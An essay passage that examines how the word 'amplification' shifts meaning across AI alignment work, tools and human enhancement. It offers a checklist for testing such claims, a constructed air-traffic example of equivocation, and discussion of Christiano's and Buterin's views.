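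Evidence about one meaning of "amplification" can support a claim about another if someone can explain why it carries over. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI generally do worse than the better of the two working alone. They were studying decision support, but the result matters for iterated amplification, which works only if H and several copies of X do better than X by itself. If an expert working with the model gives worse answers than the model does alone, training on those answers will make the model worse. But most of the experiments gave people an AI's answer to accept or change, and didn't let them split a question among several copies. The result is a good reason to test whether real people working with several copies do better than the model alone, but it isn't yet enough to expect that they won't.

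### Checking a claim

Anyone can check a claim about amplification in a few minutes:

1. Write it out in separate sentences, including any conclusion that the speaker leaves you to draw.
2. In every sentence, replace "amplify," "augment" or "merge" with a description of what changes. Either a model learns from people who had its help, or a person gets a better tool, or a person's brain works better. If none of these fits, describe what the system does.
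3. Use the same description throughout, and cross out any sentence that is no longer true.
4. Ask who could still do the work if somebody switched the AI off.
5. Look at who took part in the evidence, and whether they were training a model, using a tool or having treatment.
6. See whether the conclusion still follows from what is left.

The question about switching the AI off is useful even for honest claims about tools. Willison (2025) quotes the novelist Neal Stephenson, who recalls the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's remark that "every augmentation is also an amputation." Stephenson's main worry about AI is that students who use ChatGPT for everything learn nothing. If so, they can do more than earlier students with the AI on but less with it off.

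This constructed argument changes the meaning of "amplify" midway: "Our system amplifies air traffic controllers. Studies show that amplification reduces errors. Passengers are therefore always in human hands." In this example, the system is a model that learned from controllers and now directs planes at night without them, while the studies tested a warning light for controllers on duty. The first sentence is true if "amplifies" means "learned from". The second is false with that meaning, because the studies were about the light. The conclusion is also false, because no controller directs the planes at night. The airport may still have a good case for the model, but it would have to test the model's own error rate and say who takes over when it fails.

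### What a loose word is good for

One objection is that a vague word can bring people together. Those who train models on human judgement, those who build tools and those who want to make people smarter all hope that humans will still matter when AI is far more capable. A shared word helps them find one another, read one another's work and raise money. If they insist on exact definitions, they may spend their time arguing about who is really continuing Engelbart's work.

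Buterin's experience supports this. His 2023 essay on technology won praise from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and from an account devoted to warning that AI could kill everyone. In the interview, he said people need a vision to fight for, because those who only want to delay AI must eventually explain what the delay is for. He also thinks that a large brain-interface industry would give many people an interest in opposing AI that is fully separate from humans. Wiblin mentioned the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it didn't choose a side.

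Broad terms can also help researchers. Christiano used "iterated amplification" for a very general framework, and he hoped that work on it would also be useful for recursive reward modelling. He and a colleague believed that amplification and debate would probably either both work or both fail, which suggested that the two methods raised similar research questions. Someone who treated every method as unrelated to the others might have missed this similarity.

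But Christiano supported the connection with a reason that anyone could dispute, rather than relying on a shared word alone. Buterin, too, recommends more precision when people have to make a commitment. He thinks countries accepted the United Nations partly because it was deliberately minimal, and he wants advocates to keep the idea of AI safety minimal as well. He said people want "bright lines" so they can be sure nobody will use a rule for some other purpose.

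The loose term "human amplification" is most useful early on, when people are deciding whom to talk to, but it is too vague to guide spending or rules. A foundation with £10 million for "human amplification" could fund research on embryo selection, a tool for checking claims or a training run, and the term wouldn't help it choose. A warning light would satisfy a law requiring that AI in hospitals "augment" doctors, and perhaps so would a system that treats patients without a doctor present.
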